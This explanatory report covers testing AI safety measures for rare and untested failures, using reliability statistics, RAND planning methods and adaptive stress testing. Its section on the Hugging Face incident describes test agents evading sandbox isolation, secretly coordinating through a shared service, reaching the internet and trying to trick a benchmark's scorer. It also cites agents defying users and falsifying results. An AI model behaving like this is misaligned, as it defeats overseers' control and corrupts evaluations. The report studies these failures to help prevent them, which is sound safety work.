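# Testing AI safety measures under extreme and untested conditions

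## Why ordinary tests miss extreme conditions

Safety measures are anything developers put in place to prevent an artificial intelligence (AI) system from causing harm. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer and blocks harmful ones before they reach the user. A monitor tracks the system's behaviour over a longer stretch of work and raises an alarm if it detects a problem. A human approval step holds certain actions until a person agrees to them. Any of these can fail under conditions that nobody tested. For example, a filter that works well on short conversations may let harmful answers through late in a very long one. Research on extreme and untested conditions aims to find such failures before they occur in use, estimate how often they will occur, and help people choose between safety measures when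 they cannot agree on the probabilities. Much of this research comes from fields that faced the problem earlier, such as aviation software, self-driving cars and long-term water planning.

Testers usually check a safety measure with a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. They run the system on every input and report an average. Reward Hacking, one of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, works this way. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models, gives an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) ordinary work in 25 set situations, counts the share of runs in each situation in which the agent cheated, and publishes the mean over the 25. Its November 2026 entry for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gives 0.8%. A reader can't tell from the mean alone whether the agent cheated in 0.8% of runs in every situation or, for example, in 20%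 of runs in one situation and never in the other 24.

### How real conditions exceed a benchmark

Some failures are too rare to turn up in a small sample. If a filter lets through one harmful answer per 100,000 queries, it has a 99% chance of letting none through on a 1,000-item benchmark, but at a million queries a day it will let through about ten harmful answers daily. Ordinary software also has rare failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. No test will find such a fault in reasonable time, but if 5,000 copies of the program are running, it will cause an error about once a year.

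Other failures occur only when several conditions, each familiar on its own, combine. Testers can usually list many of the conditions, or factors, that vary in use, such as the length of a task, the language and the tools the system can reach, but nobody knows their values in advance. Ten factors with five possible values each make about 9.8 million combinations, and a benchmark of 1,000 items covers roughly one in 10,000 of them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from water planning. Researchers at the American research institute RAND tested a Southern California water agency's 2005 supply plan against 200 sets of assumptions about the future, and the plan exceeded its cost goal in 120 of them. Three of the six factors they varied explained the high costs, but only when they coincided, so a tester who changed one factor at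 a time would have found nothing wrong. The three were a fall in rainfall of 10% or more, a drop of at least 3% in the rain that seeps into the region's aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

The same plan shows what happens when a factor is missing from the list. The agency had not considered climate change when it wrote the plan, and repeating its calculations for groundwater and recycling would not have revealed the weakness as long as every calculation assumed the old climate. The weakness came to light after 2007, when RAND helped the agency revisit the plan and include climate change. Outsiders could identify the missing factor in that case, but there may be nobody who can do so for a new kind of AI system.

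### What a clean test result proves

Rare failures are the easiest of these problems to quantify. Suppose a safety measure fails on a share *p* of queries, and a tester draws *n* queries independently from the same mix that users will send. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disaster with a new operation.

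If an AI service passes a thousand tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a million queries a day, it could still fail as many as 3,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

Repeated runs tighten the bound on a failure rate only to the extent that they are independent. A benchmark might run each of 25 situations 100 times without a failure. If all 2,500 runs were independent, they would bound the failure rate at 0.12% with 95% confidence. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the situation, the benchmark provides only about 25 independent observations, and the bound is about 11%. Even that bound assumes that the situations are a random sample of real use, but in most benchmarks researchers wrote them.

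An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not yet happened, warns that people who use 95% bounds to be cautious may run into trouble when they base later decisions on them. If an old filter has passed 10,000 tests and a new one has passed 1,000, with no failures in either, the new filter looks ten times worse when judged by the bounds. The paper recommends starting from everything already known about the rate (the "prior") and carrying the whole range of uncertainty into later decisions.

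Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. They compared the cars with human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. In their results, all at 95% confidence, the number of test miles needed rises sharply as the harm becomes rarer.

| Miles of test driving needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
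|---|---|---|---|
| show a rate no worse than human drivers', with no failure on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show a rate 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can provide enough evidence about crashes, but not about deaths, before the cars go on sale.

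Even these totals assume that the test miles resemble ordinary driving. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) pointed out that the comparison with human drivers holds only if the test has the same range and frequency of conditions that they face. A million miles on dry motorways, for example, is weak evidence about driving in snow. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, sent to the same list in December 2025, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues objected that developers always take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before it is tested, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. Strong claims were still hard to prove with this approach, and they depended heavily on how much confidence people already had before the test.

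In the early 1990s, the target for some flight software was a failure probability of about one in a billion, which aviation engineers could not practically verify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated that meeting this target on a 10-hour flight would require a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. One test computer would take over a million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and 10,000 computers would take 114 years. They noted that budgets rarely allowed for more than ten computers.

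Repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough either. Butler and Finelli tried this on the record of a real program, where successive repairs had cut the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend held, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and finding the last one would take around 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less.

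Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by considering an observer's prior belief. If the observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t* hours without a fault, the chance that it will survive another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The program therefore has even odds of surviving another *t* hours, so even odds of lasting another billion hours require a billion hours without a fault. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million must already more or less believe the program has those odds before the test begins.

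Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a good track record could support that belief. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe products in a row, that chance is six in seven, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that the next product falls short. The calculation also treats the next product as a member of the same family as the last five, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no measure of similarity between programs that would justify this.

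AI models are in one respect easier to test than cars or flight computers, because a developer can run many copies at once and a query takes seconds. Running three million tests is mostly a matter of money, but a person or a program also has to judge the answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible but had shifted the doubt to the software that runs the tests and the "oracle" that decides whether an output is correct. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, and said the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. For an AI safety measure, the oracle is often another AI model. If it overlooks half of all failures, a clean record of *n* tests supports a bound of 6/*n* on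 the failure rate instead of 3/*n*. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 3 million tests produce 3,000 false alarms for people to read.

### One average, different dangers

Even when a test finds failures, the average rate doesn't show how they are distributed. Chemical Misuse Safeguards, another Gray Swan benchmark, measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its refusals, in this case to obtain help with chemical weapons. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, also from November 2026.

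If attempts are independent and each has a 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one break is about even after 50 attempts and about 76% after 100 (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰). The average is also 1.4% if 2% of queries break the model 70% of the time and the other 98% never do. In that case, a person who picks one query at random and repeats it 100 times has only about a 2% chance of success, while a person who knows one of the weak queries has a 97% chance of breaking the model within three tries. The two cases differ in how much the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows the behaviour in question, varies between queries, and the average does not measure that variation.

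Figures that Gray Swan lists with its November 2026 competition, in which members of the public try to break AI models, weakly suggest that success is uneven. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per attempt. They averaged more than 1,200 messages each, and anyone who sent that many with a 2.8% chance of success per message would almost certainly have achieved a break. Yet only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, did. The evidence is weak because some participants may have sent far fewer messages than others. Someone who sent ten would have had a 75% chance of achieving no breaks even if all attempts were equally likely to succeed, so many casual participants and a few very active ones could produce the same totals. Differences in skill, and in how easily the 26 tested models break, would make success more uneven.

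### Risk and deep uncertainty

The calculations so far concern risk, which analysts often define as an event's predicted probability multiplied by its predicted consequence. These calculations work when people can estimate the probability and broadly accept the estimate. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how probable the relevant conditions are. Lempert and colleagues use the term in explaining Robust Decision Making (RDM), a RAND method that tests plans against many possible futures.

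A 2007 debate in the US Congress shows how much can depend on the distinction between uncertainties that can be estimated and those that cannot. Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. Commercial estimates existed for the likelihood of attacks, but nobody could predict how generously a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that it would pay them nothing, and found that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND considered a range from no compensation to full compensation, and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any level above zero. Similarly, an AI company can use last month's queries to estimate how often its filter fails in ordinary use, but well-informed people disagree about how often a determined group will attack next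 year's system, and by what means.

More testing helps with some of this. Rare failures lie within the mix of queries that testers can already sample, so more tests, or better-chosen ones, tighten the bound on the failure rate. Testers who have a list of factors can also generate combinations that no user has yet sent, although the probability of meeting them in use remains in dispute. Neither method covers a factor that nobody listed. Suppose that a share *w* of real queries arrives under a condition absent from every test. A run of *n* clean tests bounds the failure rate on all the other queries at 3/*n*, but the rate under the absent condition could be anything from zero to one, so the overall rate could be as high as (1 − *w*) × 3/*n* + *w*. If *w* is 1%, no number of tests brings that upper bound below 1%, or 10,000 failures a day at a million queries a day. Nobody can estimate *w* for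 a condition that nobody has named. Reducing this part of the problem requires a longer list of factors, which means that someone has to think of the condition or notice it in use.

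## Defining the decision, the failures and the uncertain conditions

Testers could list factors without end, so they need a way to decide which ones to include. RDM starts with the decision the tests are meant to inform. A condition is worth testing if it could change which option people should choose.

The method grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of combat. In April 1982 a British task force set out for the Falkland Islands, two months' sailing away, and everyone knew which forces each side had. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the conflict would go. The modellers declined and said that their simulations offered insight, not predictions. RAND researchers later worked out what a model that cannot predict is good for. Analysts can run it many times under different assumptions and see which assumptions make a plan fail. RDM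 turns this idea into a cycle:

1. Structure the decision. The people involved set out their goals, the options open to them and the things they are unsure about.
2. Generate cases. Analysts run each option under many combinations of conditions and record the results.
3. Discover scenarios. A clustering algorithm searches the cases for short descriptions of the conditions in which an option tends to fail.
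4. Analyse trade-offs. The parties compare what each option gains and gives up in those scenarios.
5. Repeat. They add options or factors that the first round suggested and run the analysis again.

Analysts usually settle how likely each future is and then rank the options by their expected results. If the parties can't agree on the probabilities, they never get to the ranking, and anyone who dislikes a plan can attack the forecast behind it rather than the plan itself. In RDM, analysts instead start from the options people are already considering, find the conditions in which each one fails, and only then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to matter. Suppose one manager expects hostile documents to make up 2% of what an AI agent reads and another expects 10%. If the safety measure they are considering fails only above 40%, they don't need to agree on which estimate is right.

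The reversal helps less if the measure starts to fail at 5%, between the two forecasts. The managers must then argue about probability again, although they now know which number the argument depends on. RDM also depends heavily on its first step, because analysts cannot find a failure under a condition they never varied.

### The four-part table

RAND researchers organise the first step with a four-part table, called XLRM in RAND's 2003 book on long-term planning, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The letters stand for exogenous uncertainties (the factors), policy levers (the options), relationships, and measures of performance.

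An invented example shows how to fill it in for an AI safety measure. A firm gives its staff an AI agent that can read, edit, move and delete documents on a shared drive, and read and send e-mail on an employee's behalf. The firm's main fear is an unauthorised action that cannot be undone, such as sending a confidential contract to a stranger. It is considering three packages of safety measures. Package A is an output filter that covers the agent's commands and messages. Package B adds an automated monitor that can pause a task, and Package C adds human approval of irreversible actions.

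| Part of the table | What goes in it | The office agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain factors (X) | Conditions that the decision-maker does not control | Task length (10 to 400 steps); number of tool errors in a task (0 to 10); share of the text the agent reads that comes from untrusted documents (0% to 60%) |
| Options (L) | Actions that the decision-maker can take | Package A, B or C |
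| Relationships (R) | How factors and options together produce results | Test runs of the agent in a copy of the firm's systems |
| Performance measures (M) | Results by which people judge the options | Share of tasks with an unauthorised irreversible action; share of tasks finished; staff time spent on approvals |

A step here is one use of a software tool, and an untrusted document is anything written outside the firm. Each factor could plausibly contribute to failure: a longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong, a tool error may lead it to improvise, and an outside document may contain planted instructions.

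Where an item goes in the table depends on who is deciding. Employees choose how long their tasks are, so task length is a factor for the firm's security team. If the team can impose a limit of 100 steps, the limit becomes an option that the team can test alongside the packages.

The relationships are the hardest part to fill in for AI. In the Southern California water study, a computer model calculated the cost of the plan under each set of assumptions. But no equation gives the chance that an agent will delete the wrong folder after its seventh tool error, so the firm has to run the agent to find out. Identical settings can give different results, so each combination needs many runs. Even then, some relationships remain in dispute. One manager may believe that employees read every approval request carefully, while another believes that they click "yes" without reading after the first fifty.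 The firm can add employees' attentiveness as another factor and test both beliefs.

The ranges need as much thought as the factors. In a study of policies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, RAND researchers used an economic model with 30 uncertain inputs. They took a plausible range for each input from published estimates and kept only combinations with which the model reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000. The 1,611 combinations they assembled produced emissions for the middle of this century that differed by up to a factor of ten. Similarly, an agent's clean record on last year's 30-step tasks is compatible with very different failure rates at 400 steps. The firm should set its ranges by what could plausibly happen during the life of the decision, including conditions that don't appear in its logs.

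### Choosing a failure threshold

An algorithm that looks for failing conditions needs a yes-or-no label for each case. The firm therefore needs a rule for judging a single run and a limit on how often runs may break the rule.

"An unauthorised action that cannot be undone" is too vague to serve as the rule. "Unauthorised" could mean that the employee did not ask for the action or that company policy forbids it. "Cannot be undone" could mean that nobody can ever reverse it or that reversing it would take a week. A more precise rule would count a run as a failure if the agent takes an action that neither the employee's request nor the firm's written policy permits, and the firm's own staff cannot restore the earlier state within 24 hours. Under this rule, deleting a file that has a backup is not a failure, but e-mailing a confidential file to an outsider is.

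The limit should follow from the harm the firm can bear. If staff give the agent 2,000 tasks on each of 250 working days, it handles 500,000 tasks a year. If management could accept five failures a year, the limit is one in 100,000 tasks. By the 3/*n* bound, the firm would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a package meets this limit. A limit of one in 1,000 would require only about 3,000 such runs but would allow 500 failures a year.

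However, a limit for the whole year's work is little use for finding weak spots, because a package may fail often in rare conditions. Suppose that very long tasks full of untrusted text make up 0.1% of the work, or 500 tasks a year. A 1% failure rate on those tasks would use up the whole allowance of five failures. The firm could therefore count a package as failing under a combination of conditions if more than 1% of runs there end in failure. About 300 runs without a failure would show that a combination is below this limit. The 0.1% figure is a guess about the future, so the firm should revisit the 1% limit when it discusses how common the failing conditions are.

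The threshold also affects which factors look important. In the water study, a looser cost goal for the agency would have turned some failing futures into successes and could have changed which factors explained the remaining failures.

If the threshold is vague, the people who label the runs have to guess, and their mistakes can outnumber the real failures. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs are true failures, and an unsure reviewer also marks 5% of the harmless runs as failures. The firm then has 100 true failures and 495 false ones. An algorithm that searches this set for patterns will mostly find patterns in what confuses the reviewer.

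Near misses cause a similar problem. If the agent tries to delete a folder without permission and a tool error stops it, the firm loses nothing, but the same attempt might succeed the next day. Counting this outcome as a success would make tool errors look protective. The firm should record attempts separately from completed actions.

A vague threshold also lets people choose the exact limit after seeing the results. If a favoured package fails in 1.2% of runs, its supporters may decide that 2% was always the sensible limit. Testers can prevent this by writing the threshold down before the first run, and they can still report how the results would change at half or double the limit.

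### Finding factors that past tests left out

The three factors in the example were chosen arbitrarily. A real firm would need a method for finding its own, and the available methods differ mainly in where they start.

In hazard analysis, engineers go through the parts and connections in a system's design and ask how each could go wrong. The chemical industry uses a version called a hazard and operability study, in which a team applies a fixed set of words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than", to each flow through a plant. One flow in Package C is the approval request from the agent to an employee. Under "no", the team might consider a request that never arrives. Under "more", it might consider so many requests that the employee stops reading them, and under "other than", a request that describes a different action from the one the agent takes. None of these conditions is among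 the three factors. The method covers the connections on the diagram thoroughly but can miss one that nobody drew. It also produces long lists that someone has to cut.

Incident records list what has already gone wrong. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents built by leading AI companies defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or falsified their results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For each incident on such a list, the firm could ask which condition made it possible and check whether its own tests vary that condition. Nobody can dismiss a condition found this way as far-fetched, but the records contain only what someone noticed and wrote down, and a new kind of system has a short record.

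Another approach is to examine a plan's assumptions. RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. Planners take a written plan and list its "load-bearing" assumptions, meaning those that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. They then mark the ones that could prove wrong during the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they consider how to keep the assumption true, how to hedge in case it fails, and which signposts to watch. Signposts are observable indicators, chosen in advance, that trigger a change of plan. Package C assumes, among other things, that the agent cannot take an irreversible action without sending a request, and that the software correctly recognises which actions are irreversible. This method can identify conditions that are missing from diagrams and records. People rarely notice their own assumptions, so it works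 better if someone outside the project asks the questions.

Expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists, draws on knowledge that nobody has written down. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts judged 27 measures for reducing risk. At least 91% thought each measure technically feasible, and they rated incident reporting and the sharing of security information among the most effective. This kind of survey can rank only the items the researchers have already listed. To find missing factors, the firm would have to ask open questions, and ask each person separately before the group meets so that the first answer does not influence the others. It should also question people who are not AI specialists, because those who run its e-mail system and investigate its fraud cases may know more about what arrives in untrusted documents.

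Crisis games put people in an unfolding emergency and record what they find they need. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a RAND game about uncontrolled AI agents and argue that games are useful when people do not yet understand which factors matter in a problem. Across four two-hour runs that began in spring 2025, 50 officials, former officials and analysts played the senior advisers who recommend a response to the US president. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in game time, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

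In every run, the players most wanted to know who was responsible, because the answer would determine how to respond. They would prepare militarily against China if it had attacked, but would need to cooperate with it quickly if a rogue agent had, and they could not do both. They also wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but discovered that they did not know which machines those were or whether a partial shutdown was possible. Most of what Smith and colleagues collected therefore concerns information, capabilities and plans that a government would need, which belong among the options in the four-part table. The designers, not the players, set the central condition that agents were already out of control. A similar game about the office agent would probably reveal little about why the filter fails, but it might show that nobody at the firm can tell which employee's agent sent a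 message.

### The EU Code of Practice

Some developers have promised to do part of this work. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the broadly capable models behind products such as the office agent. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which broadly means those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

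Companies that sign the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) agree to identify risks in two ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of the chapter with company policies. They compile their own list through a structured process, which includes analysing the sources of each risk, such as the model's capabilities. They also consider risks that the Code specifies, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Under Measure 2.2 of the chapter, they then develop scenarios for every risk identified. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate", which leaves much to the company's judgement.

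A scenario in this sense is a description, written before testing, of how a risk could turn into harm. In RDM, a scenario is a region of conditions identified from the test results. A company could meet the Code's requirement with a few careful written scenarios and never vary the conditions in them. Written scenarios are still a reasonable source of factors, since each contains conditions that a tester could change. METR's (2025) example of a safety framework based on the Code also includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour, which could catch conditions that the written scenarios left out.

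The chapter applies to companies that provide models, not to AI systems built on them. The firm in the example would have no duties under it, although its supplier might. A supplier's scenarios are unlikely to cover the layout of one customer's shared drive.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of completeness

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had left off the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could see the models' full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about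 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. These counts are partly estimates, because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The agents' main aim in the attack seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so they could trick it.

The evaluation's designers had relied on the agents being cut off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents in most settings are "meant to remain isolated from one another". Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that OpenAI had tested and validated. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that supplied it. That service could reach the internet, and its makers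 had not designed it to keep users apart. The agents left notes for one another in it and exploited previously unknown flaws to get online through it. OpenAI had programs that monitor its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations.

The designers had not intended to set impossible tasks either. The benchmark's creators had said that some tasks might have no solution, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare coincidence of impossible tasks, agents that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. This resembles the water plan, whose costs rose when three conditions coincided. The claim that the coincidence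 was rare is harder to accept, because the company's own timeline shows agents passing notes and getting online without permission in May, and taking over the software service in June.

Examining the plan's assumptions would very probably have put both forms of isolation on the list, because the evaluation was safe only if they held and both depended on a service that many agents shared. An outsider who asked "what must be true for this to be safe?" would have identified them quickly. Hazard analysis would probably have found them too, if the diagram included the software service. Software was supposed to flow from the service to the agents, and applying the word "reverse" to that flow directly suggests an agent putting something into the service for others to find.

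Incident records are the strongest candidate because nobody needs to guess what a method would have found. According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note asking others for it. In late May, about six weeks before the evaluation that led to the attack, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents that were communicating through the software service. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents overloaded the service in early July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. The leaders who handled the repair did not know about the old board or did not grasp its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals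 that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's own investigation is the main source for these signals, since most fell outside the period that Wijk and colleagues examined closely.

So people inside the company had observed both factors, but what they saw did not reach the people who decided whether to test. A vague threshold may have contributed, since the staff on call in June apparently had no rule for when unexpected communication between agents should stop an evaluation. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

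Experts might have listed the factors, depending on whom OpenAI asked. The Stack relays a Financial Times report that the company had been warned its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". That account is second-hand, and the warning concerns escape, not cooperation among agents. But one of the three investigators published a personal essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If someone who studies such behaviour professionally was surprised, a small panel could easily have left out the message board.

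RAND's game would not have revealed either factor, because it began after the agents had escaped. Its players did anticipate a difficulty in the response, and asked for the ability to find out quickly who or what was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July.

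All of these judgements except the one about incident records benefit from hindsight. Nobody is known to have applied the other methods to this evaluation beforehand, and a team that did might have listed the two factors among 200 others and tested neither. A fairer trial would have several teams list conditions for evaluations now running, then later count the incidents that involved a condition on each list and compare the lists' lengths.

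Some of these events would have been difficult to list in advance by any method. Agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The model behind most of the activity had also trained during the weeks when the earlier message board existed, so it may have learned to look for one. A list of conditions in the test environment would not have included what the model had learned in training.

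The office agent example has a similar gap, because none of the three factors covers influence between agents. Every employee's agent can write to the shared drive, so a note that one agent leaves there can reach all the others. The firm can still begin by testing one agent at a time if it records "agents do not influence one another" as a load-bearing assumption. A suitable signpost would be the first file that one agent writes and another acts on without any employee having asked for it.

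## Searching for conditions in which a safety measure fails

The firm in the example now has factors, ranges and a failure threshold, but it cannot test every combination of conditions. It can spread its tests evenly over the combinations, use a program to steer them towards likely failures, or rebuild situations in which similar systems have failed. The right choice depends mainly on how common failures are and on whether the firm can tell a test that the measure nearly failed from one that it passed easily.

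### Even coverage

Latin hypercube sampling spreads a set number of test cases across the ranges of several numerical factors. For 1,000 cases, a program cuts each factor's range into 1,000 equal slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of the different factors at random. The tests therefore cover every part of each factor's range, which ordinary random sampling does not guarantee.

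Combinatorial designs suit factors with a few distinct values, such as the language of a request. A pairwise design tests every value of each factor at least once with every value of every other factor. Ten factors with five values each have 1,125 such pairs, and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair. Covering every set of three values of different factors takes at least 125 tests, and usually more.

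Both methods can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose that Package A fails only when task length, tool errors and untrusted text are all in the top tenth of their ranges. That corner is a thousandth of the space. A Latin hypercube of 1,000 cases puts one case there on average, and has about a 37% chance of putting none. If the agent fails in only one of every 20 runs in that corner, the firm has about a 5% chance of seeing any failure. If five factors had to be that high instead of three, the corner would be a hundred times smaller.

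Fixed designs also cover only the factors their designers included. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) describes how car-safety programmes such as Euro NCAP choose a few standard situations and vary a few numbers in each. In one standard test, a car approaches another that is braking. The testers vary the two cars' speeds but not, for example, whether there are road works, which make a crash much more likely.

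Even coverage is the right choice when failures are common, as they were in the Southern California water study, or when people want to map where a measure fails. The test cases are chosen without regard to the results, so if half the cases in some region fail, about half of that region is dangerous. The failures found by a steered search can't be used to estimate this, because the search favors cases that are likely to fail.

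Steering the search can save a lot of effort when failures are rare. Applied Intuition's *A Computationally Efficient, Machine Learning-Based Approach to Identify Failure Cases* (2021), a blog post by a company that sells simulation software, claims that its approach cuts simulation costs by up to 90%, but offers no experiment to support the figure. It also says the approach works best when the same inputs always produce the same result, which is rarely true of AI agents.

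### Adaptive stress testing

A search that looks for any failure at all will often return silly ones. A self-driving car cannot avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment, and its makers learn nothing from discovering this. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore set out to find the most likely path to a failure. Their method works as follows:

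1. Run the simulation one step at a time. In their aircraft tests, each step was a second and each run had at most 50 steps.
2. At each step, let a search program choose the disturbance, meaning anything uncertain that the system does not control, such as a pilot's turn.
3. Record how probable that disturbance was. If the run ends without a failure, also record how close it came to one.
4. Turn these records into a score for the run.
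5. Start again, and return more often to the choices that led to high scores.

Each step adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the score, which penalises unlikely disturbances. A run that ends in failure earns a large bonus. A run that ends safely loses more points the larger its "miss distance", such as the gap between two aircraft at their closest. This penalty guides the search towards failures before it has found any. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failing run gets the highest score. The bonus must be large enough, or an ordinary safe run will score higher than an unusual failing one.

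In the office example, suppose that 1% of tool calls return an error, 10% of documents contain instructions from outsiders, and these events are independent. A failure that requires three tool errors has a penalty of 3 × ln 0.01, or about −13.8. A failure that requires one tool error and one document with outside instructions has a penalty of ln 0.01 + ln 0.1, or about −6.9. Both receive the same bonus, so the search settles on the second failure because it is 1,000 times more likely.

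Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee's team received ACAS X as a program whose internal workings they could not read, so their search chose the "seeds" that set the simulator's random number generator. The same series of seeds always produces the same encounter, which let the search return to a promising moment and try different seeds from there. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that choosing seeds also meant the search did not have to control the sensor, aircraft and pilot models explicitly.

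Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They ran 2,000 rounds of the search from each of 100 starting positions for two aircraft, and it found a near collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 rounds, the search found one from 25 of 100 starting positions. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time as the search.

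Most of the failures had several causes. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to react, while also turning towards each other. The most useful discovery was a fault in how ACAS X handles three aircraft. It coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare encounters all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so none of them moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it, but the search found it without using that knowledge, which is a good sign that the method can find real weaknesses.

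The researchers also ran two simulators side by side and searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and 39 that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X. These encounters show each system's particular weaknesses, but the counts are not failure rates. The office firm could search the same way for tasks in which Package B fails and Package A does not. For example, the monitor might pause the agent halfway through moving a folder and leave the only copy of a file in the wrong place.

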